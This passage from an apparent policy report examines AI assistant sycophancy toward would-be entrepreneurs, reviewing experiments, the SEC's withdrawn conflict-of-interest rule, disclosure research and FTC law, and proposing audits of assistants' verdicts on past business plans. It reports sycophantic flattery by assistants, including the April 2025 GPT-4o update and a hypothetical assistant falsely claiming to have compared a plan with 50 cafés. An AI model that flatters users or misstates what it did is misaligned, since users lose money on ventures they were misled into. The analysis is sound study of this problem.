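The most likely explanation is that the assistant told people things they did not know. On questions with a correct answer, people who chatted with the ordinary assistant made errors that were 0.12 standard deviations smaller. The gap also narrowed more in conversations where the assistant stated more facts or gave more arguments against the person's leaning. A reply in which 62% of the arguments support the user's side still includes 38% that oppose it.

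Conlon and Schwardmann add that people who know an adviser is biased can correct for it. Suppose an assistant privately rates a plan at 40 out of 100 but habitually adds 20 points to please the user. A founder who has learned this hears 60 and subtracts 20 to get 40. If the developer then releases a version that adds 35, the founder hears 75, still subtracts 20, and gets 55. On this account, sycophancy misleads people when it exceeds what they are used to, which would describe the first days of the April 2025 GPT-4o update well.

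People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their first inclination than people who used it less, as the explanation predicts. But people weren't randomly assigned to use AI more or less often, so frequent users may differ in other ways.

This correction works only if the assistant's praise still varies with the quality of the idea. World Patent Marketing's praise hardly varied. If an assistant inflates every rating by 20 points, a founder can subtract them, but if it gives every plan 95, the founder can't use the ratings to tell good plans from bad ones.

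Conlon and Schwardmann therefore disagree with Batista and Griffiths partly about what users assume. In Batista and Griffiths's mathematical account, users believe the assistant's examples are a fair sample, while in Conlon and Schwardmann's account, they expect a slant and allow for it. A regular user might automatically discount "great idea!" but still take a list of successful competitors as a fair picture of the market.

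### Whether users want more flattery

Critics of AI companies often argue that competition will make sycophancy worse because users reward it. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues support this. Participants rated replies that endorsed their views 9% to 15% higher in quality than critical ones, and they trusted the model more. They were also about 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. Some described the model that agreed with them as "objective" or "fair".

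Conlon and Schwardmann found the opposite for additional flattery. After each chat, they asked people how useful and enjoyable it had been, and whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later decision. For a random 1% of participants, this choice determined which chatbot they got. People rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the ordinary one on a five-point scale. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, from an average of about 65%.

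These differences are tiny, and the last is only marginally significant. They are better evidence that extra flattery did not attract users than that it drove them away. The difference between models was larger, with people choosing GPT-5.2 again 5.6 percentage points more often than the older GPT-4o. In this setting, a developer would have gained more by improving the model than by making it more flattering.

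The two results can both be true because the researchers compared different things. Each participant in Cheng and colleagues' study rated only one reply or model, which either took their side in a quarrel or told them they were wrong. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an assistant that already favoured the user's side with one that favoured it more. People may like some validation but lose interest when it becomes excessive. This is consistent with the Meta researchers' finding that people only modestly preferred the more agreeable reply.

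OpenAI's experience is harder to reconcile with these results. According to employees, people testing the April 2025 update came back more often than those using other versions, although other users soon mocked it. The update also changed more than the amount of flattery. People's choices during a few minutes of a paid study may not predict their choices over months of ordinary use.

Neither experiment compared an ordinary assistant with one that is somewhat franker but still polite and useful, which is the change that would matter most to a founder. If users would accept that change, developers could reduce sycophancy without losing much business, but if users would leave, the commercial pressure against it is real even though nobody wants more flattery than they already get.

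People's reasons for seeking advice may also matter. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were more likely to want an AI conversation about decisions that were complex or had a correct answer, and less likely to want one about moral decisions. Whether a product will sell is a complex question with a correct answer, so founders might value accuracy when they ask an AI about it.

### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

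In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues randomly gave some of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs access to a GPT-4 business assistant. They followed the businesses for five months and compared the revenues and profits of those with and without the assistant.

The researchers could not detect an average effect, but results differed between owners whose businesses had been doing better than the median at the start and those whose businesses had been doing worse. In the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the stronger businesses gained more than 15% and the weaker ones lost nearly 10%. An earlier working paper by Otis and colleagues put the loss at about 8%. If the two groups counted equally, a 15% gain and a 10% loss would average to a 2.5% gain, which would be hard to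 distinguish from zero in businesses whose income varies a lot.

The stronger and weaker owners differed in which suggestions they followed. According to Lu and colleagues, exploratory analyses suggested that stronger owners tended to make changes tailored to their own business, while weaker owners were more likely to adopt generic advice, such as lowering prices or advertising more, even when it did not suit their situation. The researchers found no evidence that stronger owners asked better questions or received better advice.

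Advice that sounds reasonable can lose a business money. Suppose a shop buys an item for 80 shillings and sells it for 100, and an AI assistant suggests cutting the price by 10%. The profit per item would fall from 20 shillings to 10, so the shop would have to sell twice as many to earn the same amount. An owner who knows their margins might reject the suggestion, while one who doesn't might try it and lose money.

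Otis and colleagues did not measure flattery, and their results can be explained without it. An assistant can give every owner the same honest list of ideas and still leave some of them worse off. This problem differs from the one in the invention promotion cases, where firms used praise to sell their own services. A more candid assistant might not have helped a Kenyan shopkeeper who chose the wrong idea from the list, unless it had also asked about the shop's costs or warned that price cuts often backfire.

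The study also tells us little about starting a business, since all the participants already had one.

### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict disappears when the comparison groups are set side by side.

| Study | Task | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Judging one's part in a personal conflict | An AI that disapproved | People felt more in the right |
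| Batista and Griffiths | Finding a hidden number rule | An AI that gave random examples | Far fewer people found the rule |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Making 30 kinds of economic and social decision | No AI | Opposite choices moved closer |
| Otis and colleagues | Running an existing business | Owners without the AI adviser | No detectable average effect |

Conlon and Schwardmann asked whether an ordinary assistant is better than no advice, while Cheng and colleagues, and Batista and Griffiths, asked whether a sycophantic assistant is worse than one that behaves differently. An assistant can be both, since a founder might make a better decision with a somewhat flattering assistant than alone, and a better one still with a frank assistant. Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest this, because most of the benefit vanished when they made the assistant more sycophantic.

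This weakens the strongest claim about the harm of AI flattery, that ordinary assistants leave people worse off than if they had never asked, but not the claim that sycophancy makes advice worse than it could be.

Participants could also learn more from the assistant in some tasks than in others. An assistant has a good deal of information about tax calculations and investment funds, and could explain some of it in three minutes. It had no information about the participants' quarrels beyond what they told it, so it could offer little except a judgement. In the number puzzle, participants depended on the assistant for new evidence, so the examples it chose largely determined what they could learn. Advice on a new business combines all of these situations. An assistant may have information about typical profit margins for cafés, but it has only the founder's account of why a particular café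 will be different.

People may also defend a business idea more strongly than a choice about how to split $3. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and other decisions, but their moral decisions did not ask people to judge their own past behaviour. They acknowledge that flattery may have a stronger effect when people's identity is at stake. The Canadian inventors, who had spent an average of $6,625 before anyone evaluated their idea, probably had more of their identity at stake than someone allocating a few dollars in an online study.

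The narrowing effect should also be applied to founders with care because it moved both groups. An assistant with the same effect on business decisions would make eager people slightly more cautious and hesitant people slightly bolder, so the total number of new businesses might hardly change. If most people who ask about an idea already want to go ahead, the assistant would hold some of them back, whereas an invention promoter would encourage them.

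### What research on founders adds

Lu and colleagues' review connects AI flattery with overconfidence among entrepreneurs. It cites several surveys in which people who used AI tools were more confident that they could launch a business and had stronger intentions to do so. These surveys show only an association, and ambitious people may be quicker to adopt new tools. Greater confidence can also be useful, since self-doubt keeps some capable people from starting a business.

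The review distinguishes this confidence from overconfidence. AI can improve people's work without improving their judgment of how much they know, so they may credit themselves with the assistant's skills. In another study the review cites, participants accepted more than half of the incorrect solutions an AI gave them. Lu and colleagues suggest that flattery could make such errors worse by reducing founders' attention to evidence against their plans. But their evidence on the effects of flattery comes mainly from Cheng and colleagues, whose participants were discussing personal conflicts.

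The most direct evidence about founders comes from interviews. In *Artificial intelligence and new venture creation*, D’Angelo, Cavallo and colleagues (2026) studied one start-up building a platform to help job seekers write résumés and social media posts. They conducted 16 interviews with its two founders and four outside consultants, mainly between October 2024 and January 2025.

The finding that AI's replies reinforced founders' existing beliefs comes from this one company. According to the review, its founders also found ways to guard against this effect, such as checking evidence, considering alternative scenarios and comparing the AI's answers with established business frameworks.

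These interviews show how a cycle of reinforcement can develop, but not how common it is. The two founders were not typical, since they came from corporate storytelling and brand communication, had paid advisers and used AI heavily. D'Angelo and colleagues also had no similar company that didn't use AI to compare with, and founders have always found people and articles that agree with them.

Lu and colleagues recommend asking an assistant open or critical questions instead of ones that assume success. A founder could replace "Why will my app succeed?" with "What would have to be true for this app to make money, and which of those things is least likely?" This is free, but it relies on the founder to correct the problem, and the founders most convinced by their idea may be the least likely to try.

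### No trial of praise and new businesses

A review by Lu and colleagues of research published up to July 2026 describes no trial that tested whether AI praise makes people start or fund a business. None of the four experiments above tested this either. It is plausible that flattering assistants lead people into bad ventures, but the evidence so far comes from individual cases and from experiments about other decisions.

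*How Founder Expertise Shapes the Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Cao and Bhatia, 2025) examines whether AI increases the number of new businesses. It compares types of digital venture in which founders used AI to different degrees, before and after the tools became widely available. According to Lu and colleagues, Cao and Bhatia found that AI lowered the barriers to starting a business, and that new ventures increased more among founders who lacked management experience or advanced business education.

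Those founders might also be the most easily swayed by praise. But AI makes it cheaper to write software, build websites and prepare business plans, which could produce the whole increase without any flattery. Cao and Bhatia studied the effect of having the tools, not the effect of the tools' feedback on ideas.

Some of the new ventures may be weak. Another study in the review found that more people launched products alone after ChatGPT's release, but their share of the highest-ranked products did not rise. A growing proportion of solo launches also received no updates within a year. Their founders may have been overconfident, or they may have sensibly tested an idea cheaply and dropped it when nobody was interested. A founder who abandons a weekend project loses much less than one who pays an invention promoter $10,000.

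A trial could separate these explanations. Researchers could recruit people who have an idea but have not yet spent much on it, and randomly assign them to an ordinary assistant, a franker one with the same knowledge, or no assistant. They would then record what people spent over the following year, whether they launched, and how much they earned or lost. This design would not require deliberately giving people flattering advice about their savings, which would be hard to justify.

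In the Canadian study, 29% of inventors kept spending money after an expert told them to stop. If 29% of people with the frank assistant and 39% of those with the ordinary one went on to spend money, such a trial would need only about 350 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a difference in profits would take many more people and more time, because so few new products make any money.

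## The SEC's proposal on conflicts of interest in predictive software

Most of the rules for invention promoters and business sellers require the firm to disclose its record. In July 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates brokers and investment advisers, proposed a stricter rule for software that influences investors. A firm whose software put the firm's interests ahead of investors' would have had to remove the conflict or its effect rather than just disclose it. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

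### Which software the proposal covered

The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023) defines "covered technology" as any algorithm, model or similar process that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs investment-related behaviors or outcomes". The definition includes the large language models behind AI assistants and a spreadsheet that suggests how to divide savings between shares and bonds.

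The proposal applied only when a firm used such software in dealing with investors. It would cover a trading app's notifications and a broker's email passing on a recommendation that software had produced. It would not cover software for settling trades or a chatbot that only reset passwords. If the chatbot also answered questions about what to buy, the firm would have to consider everything the chatbot did.

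At the time, 15,402 investment advisers and 3,504 broker-dealers were registered with the SEC. The proposal covered advisers' dealings with all their clients, including institutions, but it covered broker-dealers' dealings only with individuals investing for themselves or their families.

### How a firm would test for a conflict

The SEC set out three steps:

1. The firm examines each use of the software, including uses it can reasonably foresee, and tests whether the software takes the firm's interests into account.
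2. It decides whether any such conflict puts its own interests, or those of its staff, ahead of the investor's.
3. If so, it promptly eliminates the conflict or neutralises its effect.

Under the first step, any consideration of the firm's interests counts as a conflict, however little weight it has. The second step separates harmless conflicts from harmful ones. For example, an adviser's financial model may show both a client's likely return on an investment and the fee the adviser would earn. That is a conflict, but it may not affect the advice. If the model rejects investments that are good for clients because the fee is too low, it puts the adviser's interests ahead of the clients'.

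A hypothetical example shows the difference between eliminating a conflict and neutralising it. Suppose an automated adviser scores each fund on its benefit to the client, then adds points for the revenue the fund brings the firm.

| Fund | Client benefit | Firm revenue | Total | Total without revenue | Total with client benefit doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another company's fund | 80 | 0 | 80 | 80 | 160 |
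| The firm's own fund | 76 | 6 | 82 | 76 | 158 |

The software recommends the firm's own fund, although the other fund is better for the client. The firm can eliminate the conflict by deleting the revenue points. It can also try to neutralise the conflict by giving the client's benefit more weight, and doubling it is enough here. But if the firm's own fund scored 78 for client benefit, its total after doubling would be 162, and the software would still recommend the worse fund. The extra weight has to be large enough for every case in which the firm will use the software.

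A firm can check whether revenue data changes the software's recommendations with an A/B test, running the software with and without the data and comparing the results. The SEC wanted firms to test software before first using it, after any material change, and periodically afterwards, because some models' outputs drift over time.

Language models are harder to test. The SEC acknowledged that a firm might not be able to tell whether a model trained on the whole internet took the firm's interests into account. The firm would still be responsible for the result. It could add features that explain the model's outputs, limit what staff used the model for, or treat the uncertainty as a conflict and neutralise it. If none of these worked, the firm probably could not use the model with investors.

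### Why the SEC did not rely on disclosure

Disclosure is the usual remedy for conflicts of interest. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah's *The Limits of Transparency* calls its ubiquity the "one striking constant" across very different policies.

The SEC thought disclosure would work badly for software that behaves differently with different investors. A single notice at the start of the relationship would have to cover every conflict that might arise, so it would be long and vague. A notice with each message would be more specific, but investors would receive so many that they would probably stop reading them.

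Some software also influences people without misinforming them. A trading app can use badges, leaderboards and notifications to encourage frequent trading, which tends to lower investors' returns. An investor who knows that the app earns money from each trade may still respond to its notifications. Biased software can affect more people than a biased human adviser can, because it can reach all of a firm's customers at once.

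The SEC's main example was a case it settled with Charles Schwab in 2022. The SEC alleged that Schwab advertised its "no fee" automated portfolios as the product of a disciplined method, when it had in fact preset the share held in cash to guarantee revenue for an affiliate. Like Davison's false claim to share a stake in its customers' inventions, the missing fee could suggest that the firm had little to gain from its own advice. However, the SEC accused Schwab of failing to disclose the conflict, so the case does not show that disclosure would have failed.

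### The objections and the withdrawal

The industry was arguing against new rules before the proposal appeared. In 2021 the SEC asked for views on apps that use games, prompts and similar features to engage investors, and received more than 2,300 comments. Robinhood, which runs a popular trading app, replied that conflicts of interest were not new in finance and that investors could navigate them if firms disclosed them adequately. Two trade bodies, the Investment Adviser Association and the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, generally opposed new rules. But a legal clinic at Pace University wrote that price notifications led people to trade more often than was good for them.

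Another objection is that the proposal was too broad. A firm would have had to evaluate, document and periodically retest even a simple spreadsheet if it used the results to advise investors. The SEC would have accepted simpler tests for simpler tools, but the paperwork could still have discouraged firms from using harmless or helpful software.

The commissioners voted 3–2 to issue the proposal, according to the legal news site JD Supra. In June 2025 the SEC withdrew it along with other proposals it had issued between March 2022 and November 2023. The notice of withdrawal, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), states that the agency does not intend to issue final rules on any of them and would have to issue a new proposal if it decided to pursue such rules.

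### The duties that remain

The withdrawal left brokers and advisers with the duties they already had. The main one for brokers is Regulation Best Interest, which the SEC adopted in 2019. Investment advisers have a fiduciary duty, which means they must serve the client's best interest and not put their own ahead of it.

| | When it applies | What the firm must do about a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn proposal | A broker or adviser uses covered software in dealing with an investor | Eliminate or neutralise it if it puts the firm first |
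| Regulation Best Interest | A broker makes a recommendation to a retail customer | Disclose, mitigate or eliminate it, and never put the firm first |
| Fiduciary duty | An adviser serves a client | Eliminate it, or disclose it fully enough for the client to give informed consent |

These duties require more than a warning in small print. If a conflict is too complicated for a client to understand, the client cannot give informed consent, and the SEC believes the adviser must then reduce the conflict.

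The largest gap concerns brokers whose customers choose their own investments. Regulation Best Interest applies only to recommendations, so it doesn't cover an app's prompts to trade unless they amount to recommendations. Laws against fraud and industry rules on fair communication still apply. The proposal would have closed this gap by covering prompts as well as recommendations.

The distinction also matters for general-purpose assistants, because much of their encouragement is not a recommendation. An assistant that says "This idea has real potential" is not telling the user to spend money, but it may make them more willing to. The duties in the table apply to brokers and investment advisers, though, and an assistant that discusses someone's plan for a café is not acting as either.

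### An experiment in which disclosure backfired

The SEC focused mostly on the limits of what investors can read and understand. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) had found that disclosure can also make the advice itself worse.

The details are in Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. The researchers recruited 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University and made some of them estimators, who had to guess the value of six jars of coins after seeing each one for about ten seconds from about three feet away. The others were advisers, who could examine the jars closely and knew that each contained between $10 and $30. Each adviser wrote down a suggested value, which the researchers passed to an estimator.

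Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses, up to $5. The researchers randomly assigned the advisers to three groups. Advisers in the first group also earned more when the estimator was accurate. Advisers in the other two earned more when the estimator guessed too high, up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 above the true value. One of these two groups had to disclose this incentive in large bold type directly under the advice.

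The jars were worth $18.16 on average. The table gives averages for each jar.

| | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
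| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Estimators were more sceptical when they knew about the conflict. Their guesses averaged $3.35 below the advice when the conflict was hidden and $6.02 below it when it was disclosed. But this extra $2.67 discount did not offset the rise in the advice itself, which was $4.00 higher with disclosure. Disclosure cut the estimators' earnings by about a fifth and raised the advisers' by about a quarter, though these changes fell just short of statistical significance. The increase in the estimators' errors was statistically significant.

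The average guess in the disclosure group, $18.14, was almost exactly right, but individual guesses were less accurate than in the other groups. Some people discounted the advice too much and others too little, and their errors cancelled out in the average. They knew from the notice which way the advice was biased but not by how much.

Cain suggests two reasons why advisers exaggerated more after disclosing. They may have expected estimators to discount the advice and inflated it to compensate. They may also have felt less guilty because they had given fair warning. The researchers call this second effect moral licensing.

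Software has no guilt to relieve, so moral licensing could affect only the people who design and sell an assistant. The first mechanism could arise without anyone intending it. Suppose a company adds a notice about commissions, users become warier of praise, and the company keeps training its model to produce replies that lead to purchases. Stronger praise might overcome that wariness, in which case training would favour it.

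### Later evidence on disclosure

People tended to underestimate the value of the coin jars, so an inflated suggestion could accidentally bring a guess closer to the truth, and distrusting it could make the guess worse. That is why estimators whose advisers had a hidden conflict were no less accurate than those whose advisers had none. The researchers checked this by measuring errors against what unbiased advisers thought the jars were worth. The average error was then $3.41 with no conflict, $4.52 with a hidden one and $6.20 with a disclosed one, so disclosure still made guesses less accurate.

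In a second experiment in the dissertation, which used a more familiar task, 261 people estimated or advised on the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four houses, and advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested an average of $236,137, or 24% too much, while those who disclosed the conflict suggested $255,394, or 34% too much. This time estimators discounted the advice significantly more when they knew about the conflict, and doing so tended to make their guesses more accurate. A clear warning can therefore help people resist bad advice on a subject they know something about, even though it also makes the advice worse.

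Vague warnings seem to do much less. Cain and Moore asked 112 students questions such as how many people live in the US, and gave them suggested answers that were 50% too high or too low. They told some students that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answer up or down, and others only that the person "may have been trying" to influence them. Neither warning made a significant difference, and the students' answers stayed close to the suggestions.

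Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, re-examined why disclosure can backfire and again found that it can lead advisers to give more biased advice. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, looked at what might prevent this. They also used coin jars but gave advisers a reputation to protect. They agree that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse, and add that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

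Reputation is a weaker safeguard when clients cannot tell good advice from bad. In the original experiment, the researchers announced the jars' true values during the last three rounds. Even this did not help the estimators, although three rounds may have been too few to learn from. A founder gets much slower feedback, and cannot tell from the failure of one café whether the assistant's opinion was reasonable at the time.

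*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) argues that disclosure helps most in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain is defending his own earlier results, but the point is relevant to AI. A model trained on users' approval can be biased without anyone intending to deceive them, so a notice that implies dishonesty would be inaccurate, and a milder one might have little effect.

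These studies are better evidence against disclosing an adviser's motive than against disclosing the adviser's track record. A listener told "I am paid more if you guess high" still has to work out the size of the bias, but could correct for it if told "My suggestions have been 34% too high on average." The customer success rates that the court ordered Davison to publish are closer to a track record.

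### How an assistant's maker could gain from a venture

Whether any of this applies to an assistant depends on how its developer earns money. Developers sell subscriptions, but one that charged for usage, carried advertising or took commissions could have a stronger interest in what a user decides.

| Source of income | When encouraging a venture would pay |
|---|---|
| Subscription | If the user stays subscribed longer or upgrades |
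| Fees for the amount of use | If the user keeps working on the venture with the assistant |
| Credits on an app-building platform | If the user starts building the product |
| Advertising | If the user becomes a likelier customer for advertisers, such as web designers |
| Commission on purchases | If the user buys equipment or stock |
| Referral fee from a company-formation or patent service | If the user registers a company or applies for a patent |

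At the top of the table, the maker's income depends least on a "yes". If an assistant talks a subscriber out of opening a café, the subscriber can keep using the assistant for recipes, tax questions or a better business idea, and may trust it more. A referral fee from a patent service is much closer to an invention promoter's business, because the maker earns nothing from a user who doesn't go ahead.

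The amounts per person would still be very different. Suppose 10 million people ask an assistant about a business idea, and its maker receives $50 for each one who registers a company through a partner. If warmer replies raise the share who register from 4% to 5%, the maker gains $5 million. That is only 50 cents for each person who asked, compared with hundreds of dollars for each person to whom Davison made a first offer. The maker would have little reason to push any one user hard, as Davison's salespeople did, but it could still profit from a slight bias that no single user would notice, which is the problem of scale that worried the SEC.

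A company might respond by withholding advertisers' payments and commission rates from the model that writes its replies. That would remove the most direct conflict, as deleting the revenue points would in the fund example. But income can also influence replies through the choice of model. If a company tests two versions and releases the one whose users buy more or return more often, it may select the more flattering version, as OpenAI seems to have done in April 2025. This can happen even if neither version has any information about revenue.

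The SEC anticipated this kind of indirect influence, and under its proposal a firm would not have eliminated the conflict by replacing revenue with a proxy for it. The relevant A/B test for an assistant would compare how often versions chosen with and without revenue or a proxy for it approve of the same weak business plans.

A company that completely separated its advertising business from its assistant could still make the assistant flatter users by training it on their ratings. Financial incentives alone therefore do not explain the sycophantic and delusional outputs that US state attorneys general wrote to AI companies about in December 2025.

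## Which rules could apply to assistants

Congress, the states and the FTC wrote their rules on invention promoters and business sellers for firms that take money for a particular idea or opportunity. A general-purpose assistant gives opinions on ideas, but its developer charges for something else. Most of these specific rules therefore do not cover it, but the general law against deception may.

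### Whether section 297 covers an assistant

Opening an account with an AI company creates a contract, even if the account is free. The federal invention promotion law, as reproduced by govinfo, does not explicitly require a customer to pay, although its exclusion of customers who defaulted on payment from the client count suggests that customers are expected to. But the contract must be for finding, or trying to find, a company to market the customer's invention, and an assistant that only calls a folding ladder a great idea is not doing this. Even a list of ten ladder manufacturers is probably not enough, because the inventor still has to approach them.

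A company might advertise an AI agent that writes to manufacturers and negotiates a licence for an inventor. It would probably owe the same five disclosures as InventHelp, because it would be trying to find a firm for its customer and the Act makes no exception for software. A general assistant might send the same emails if asked, but the Act covers only firms that advertise the service. It also does not cover ventures without an invention, such as most cafés.

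### Whether Section 5 covers an assistant

Section 5 of the FTC Act has no such definitions and already applies to AI companies. The easier cases concern a company's claims about its product. In January 2025 the FTC issued an order against DoNotPay over its claims for an AI "robot lawyer", according to *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), a post on the law firm blog Inside Privacy. A company that advertised an AI that "picks winning start-ups" would likewise need evidence for that claim.

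Section 5 is harder to apply to the replies themselves. The FTC's draft policy statement of July 2026 offers one way to do it, because it treats a hidden design objective as a possible deception. The think tank TechFreedom (2026) quotes the draft's premise that "truth and accuracy are in many cases implicit objectives in requests to AI systems". A founder who asks whether to spend $40,000 on a café surely wants an accurate answer. If the developer has trained the model to please users without telling them, the founder may misunderstand what kind of answer they are getting.

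*Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (Sayyed, 2026) gives several reasons this route may fail. The FTC may need surveys or similar evidence that reasonable consumers take the implied claim from a company's marketing, and a phrase like "Like an expert in your pocket" may be puffery. The FTC's draft statement cites a figure that people accept AI answers without checking them over 90% of the time. That may show that people rely on the answers, but not what they believe about how developers train the model. A request for advice may also have no single accurate answer for the FTC to compare with the reply.

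It is hard to prove from a single reply that an assistant was wrong to call a plan promising. Good plans often fail, so a café's closing does not prove that its plan was unpromising. The problem is less serious when there are a thousand replies to examine. If an assistant calls nine plans in ten promising, and those plans do hardly better than the rest, the word means almost nothing. A survey could establish what users thought it meant.

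Sayyed would limit enforcement to facts that someone can check, such as whether a system consulted the sources it named. That would still cover some harmful praise. For example, an assistant might tell a founder that it has compared a plan with 50 similar cafés when it has compared none. This is a false statement of fact, much like World Patent Marketing's claim about its review team. But the developer would probably call it a hallucination, which the FTC's draft would treat more leniently.

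Section 5 applies more clearly if a company sells the same model as a startup adviser. Suppose it charges $99 a month for an "AI investor panel" that scores business ideas out of 100. Buyers could reasonably take the score as fact, so the company needs evidence that the scores predict something. If it also sells a $2,000 launch package to people with high scores, it has a promoter's conflict of interest. Minnesota's law on invention services might also apply if the product helped inventors patent or license their ideas. The Business Opportunity Rule would apply only if the company also made one of the promises the rule covers, such as a promise to provide customers.

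State consumer protection law might also apply. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies about sycophantic and delusional outputs (PYMNTS, *Dozens of State AGs Demand AI Companies Fix 'Delusion' Outputs by Chatbots*, 2025). The attorneys general called such outputs "dark patterns", a term for designs that manipulate users, and warned that companies might be liable under existing laws (Fox Rothschild, *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs*, 2025). They were responding to deaths and mental health crises rather than business losses, and courts do not have to accept their view.

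Disclaimers may protect an AI company from users' lawsuits better than they protected Davison. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court rejected a defamation claim in May 2025. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court found that, because of ChatGPT's warnings, no reasonable person could have taken its output as actual fact. But that claim concerned false statements about someone other than the user, whereas a founder would argue that the company had misled its own user. Under the net-impression test, a general warning has often failed to correct specific praise.

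### Nine rules and their equivalents

Lawmakers could still use the existing rules as models for new ones. The table separates a general assistant from a product that a company sells specifically as a startup adviser.

| Existing rule | Who would hold the data | General assistant | Paid startup adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable-verdict rate | Developer or outside tester | Altered: use a fixed set of test plans | Unchanged, plus the test plans |
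| Customer success rate | Users | Not suitable | Altered: survey customers and count all their costs |
| Share of income that depends on success | Developer | Altered: income that depends on users going ahead | Altered in the same way |
| Ban on implied selection | Outside tester | Almost unchanged | Unchanged |
| Net-profit statement beside success stories | The founders featured | Unchanged in advertising | Unchanged |
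| Proof for earnings claims | Developer | Unchanged in advertising, altered in replies | Unchanged in advertising, altered in replies |
| Waiting period | Whoever takes the payment | Not suitable, unless the assistant makes purchases | Unchanged for expensive packages |
| Record-keeping | Developer | Altered: keep tests and model versions | Altered in the same way |
| Undercover testing | Outside tester | Unchanged | Unchanged |

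### Favourable verdicts and customer success

A developer could use its users' conversations to estimate how often its assistant calls a plan worth pursuing. But the result would depend on who the users were, since an assistant popular with experienced founders ought to approve more plans than one popular with beginners. Giving every assistant the same set of test plans removes this difference, and outsiders can do it without reading anyone's conversations.

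A developer could also lower its rate without improving its advice. It could train the model to hedge by complimenting plans without quite saying "yes", or to reject half of all plans at random. It could even have the model decline to judge business ideas, much as InventHelp says it does not evaluate inventions. Testers could deal with hedging by asking ordinary readers whether a reply would encourage them to go ahead. They could detect random rejections only by comparing the model's verdicts with outcomes.

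The customer success rate works badly for a general assistant because a promoter's definition compares what a customer received only with the firm's own fees. If a founder paid $20 a month for an assistant, or $240 a year, and received $300 from a café that lost them $50,000, they would count as a success.

The developer would have to follow users' finances for years to calculate a better figure. By the time it had a result, it would probably have replaced the model that gave the advice. If it relied on volunteers, it would hear mainly from people who had done well. A startup adviser with 3,000 paying customers could reasonably survey them all, report how many did not answer, and publish the share who had covered all their costs.

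### An audit on past plans

The developer of a general assistant can have its verdicts audited without tracking users or waiting for their results. An auditor can collect old business plans, find out which ones succeeded, remove names and other clues, and submit each plan to the assistant as if it were new. The auditor then has both a verdict and an outcome for every plan.

The following numbers are invented. Of 1,000 past plans, 70 succeeded, so the base rate is 7%. The auditor submits all 1,000 plans to two assistants.

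| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Plans approved | 900 | 150 |
| Approved plans that succeeded | 68 | 45 |
| Chance of success after approval | 7.6% | 30% |
| Plans rejected | 100 | 850 |
| Rejected plans that succeeded | 2 | 25 |
| Chance of success after rejection | 2% | 2.9% |

Assistant A's approval raises a founder's chance of success from 7% to only 7.6%, while B's raises it to 30%. Luck is very unlikely to explain this difference, since with these sample sizes the margin of error runs from about 6% to 9% for A and from about 23% to 38% for B. A's rare rejections are still informative, since only two of the 100 plans it rejected succeeded.

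As with the Canadian grades, the share of correct verdicts would be misleading. B was right about 870 of the 1,000 plans, but an assistant that rejected them all would have been right about 930.

B would also have discouraged 25 of the 70 founders who succeeded, compared with two for A. If every founder follows the advice, A's users have 23 more successes than B's and 727 more failures. B is therefore the better adviser unless a success is worth more than about 32 times what a failure costs. For a café that could lose $100,000, a success would have to be worth more than about $3.2 million for A to be the better adviser. For a weekend software project that costs $200, it would have to be worth more than about $6,300.

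The auditor can then resubmit the same plans, reworded as if by an eager founder who has already quit a job. Suppose B now approves 400 plans, of which 55 succeeded. The success rate among approved plans is then only 13.8%, less than half what it was before, although the plans are the same. The 250 additional approvals directly measure sycophancy, and an auditor could count them without knowing any outcomes.

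There is some evidence that a model's replies to standard messages like these can predict how its advice affects people. Conlon and Schwardmann found that AI advice narrowed the gap between opposite choices less in tasks where the model's first reply to a standard message favoured the user's side more strongly.

The audit result applies only to plans like those in the test. If 2% of real users' plans would succeed, a plan that B approved would have about a 10% chance of success, assuming B recognised good and bad plans as well as it did in the test. Obscure cases, such as the Canadian Innovation Centre's, are safer to use in the test than famous ones. Developers might train their models on any plans the auditor published, so the auditor should keep most of them secret. Old cases may be a poor guide to new kinds of business. The audit measures the quality of the advice, not how many people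 followed it or what they lost.

### Income, selection and success stories

The court made Davison publish the share of its income that came from royalties because the firm had exaggerated its stake in customers' success. A developer that sells only subscriptions would report 0%, which would be accurate but uninformative. A better measure is the share of income that depends on users going ahead with their ventures, such as commissions on equipment or referral fees from company-formation services. The developer has these figures in its accounts. It could disguise this income by charging partners a flat annual sum instead of a fee per customer, so a rule should count both.

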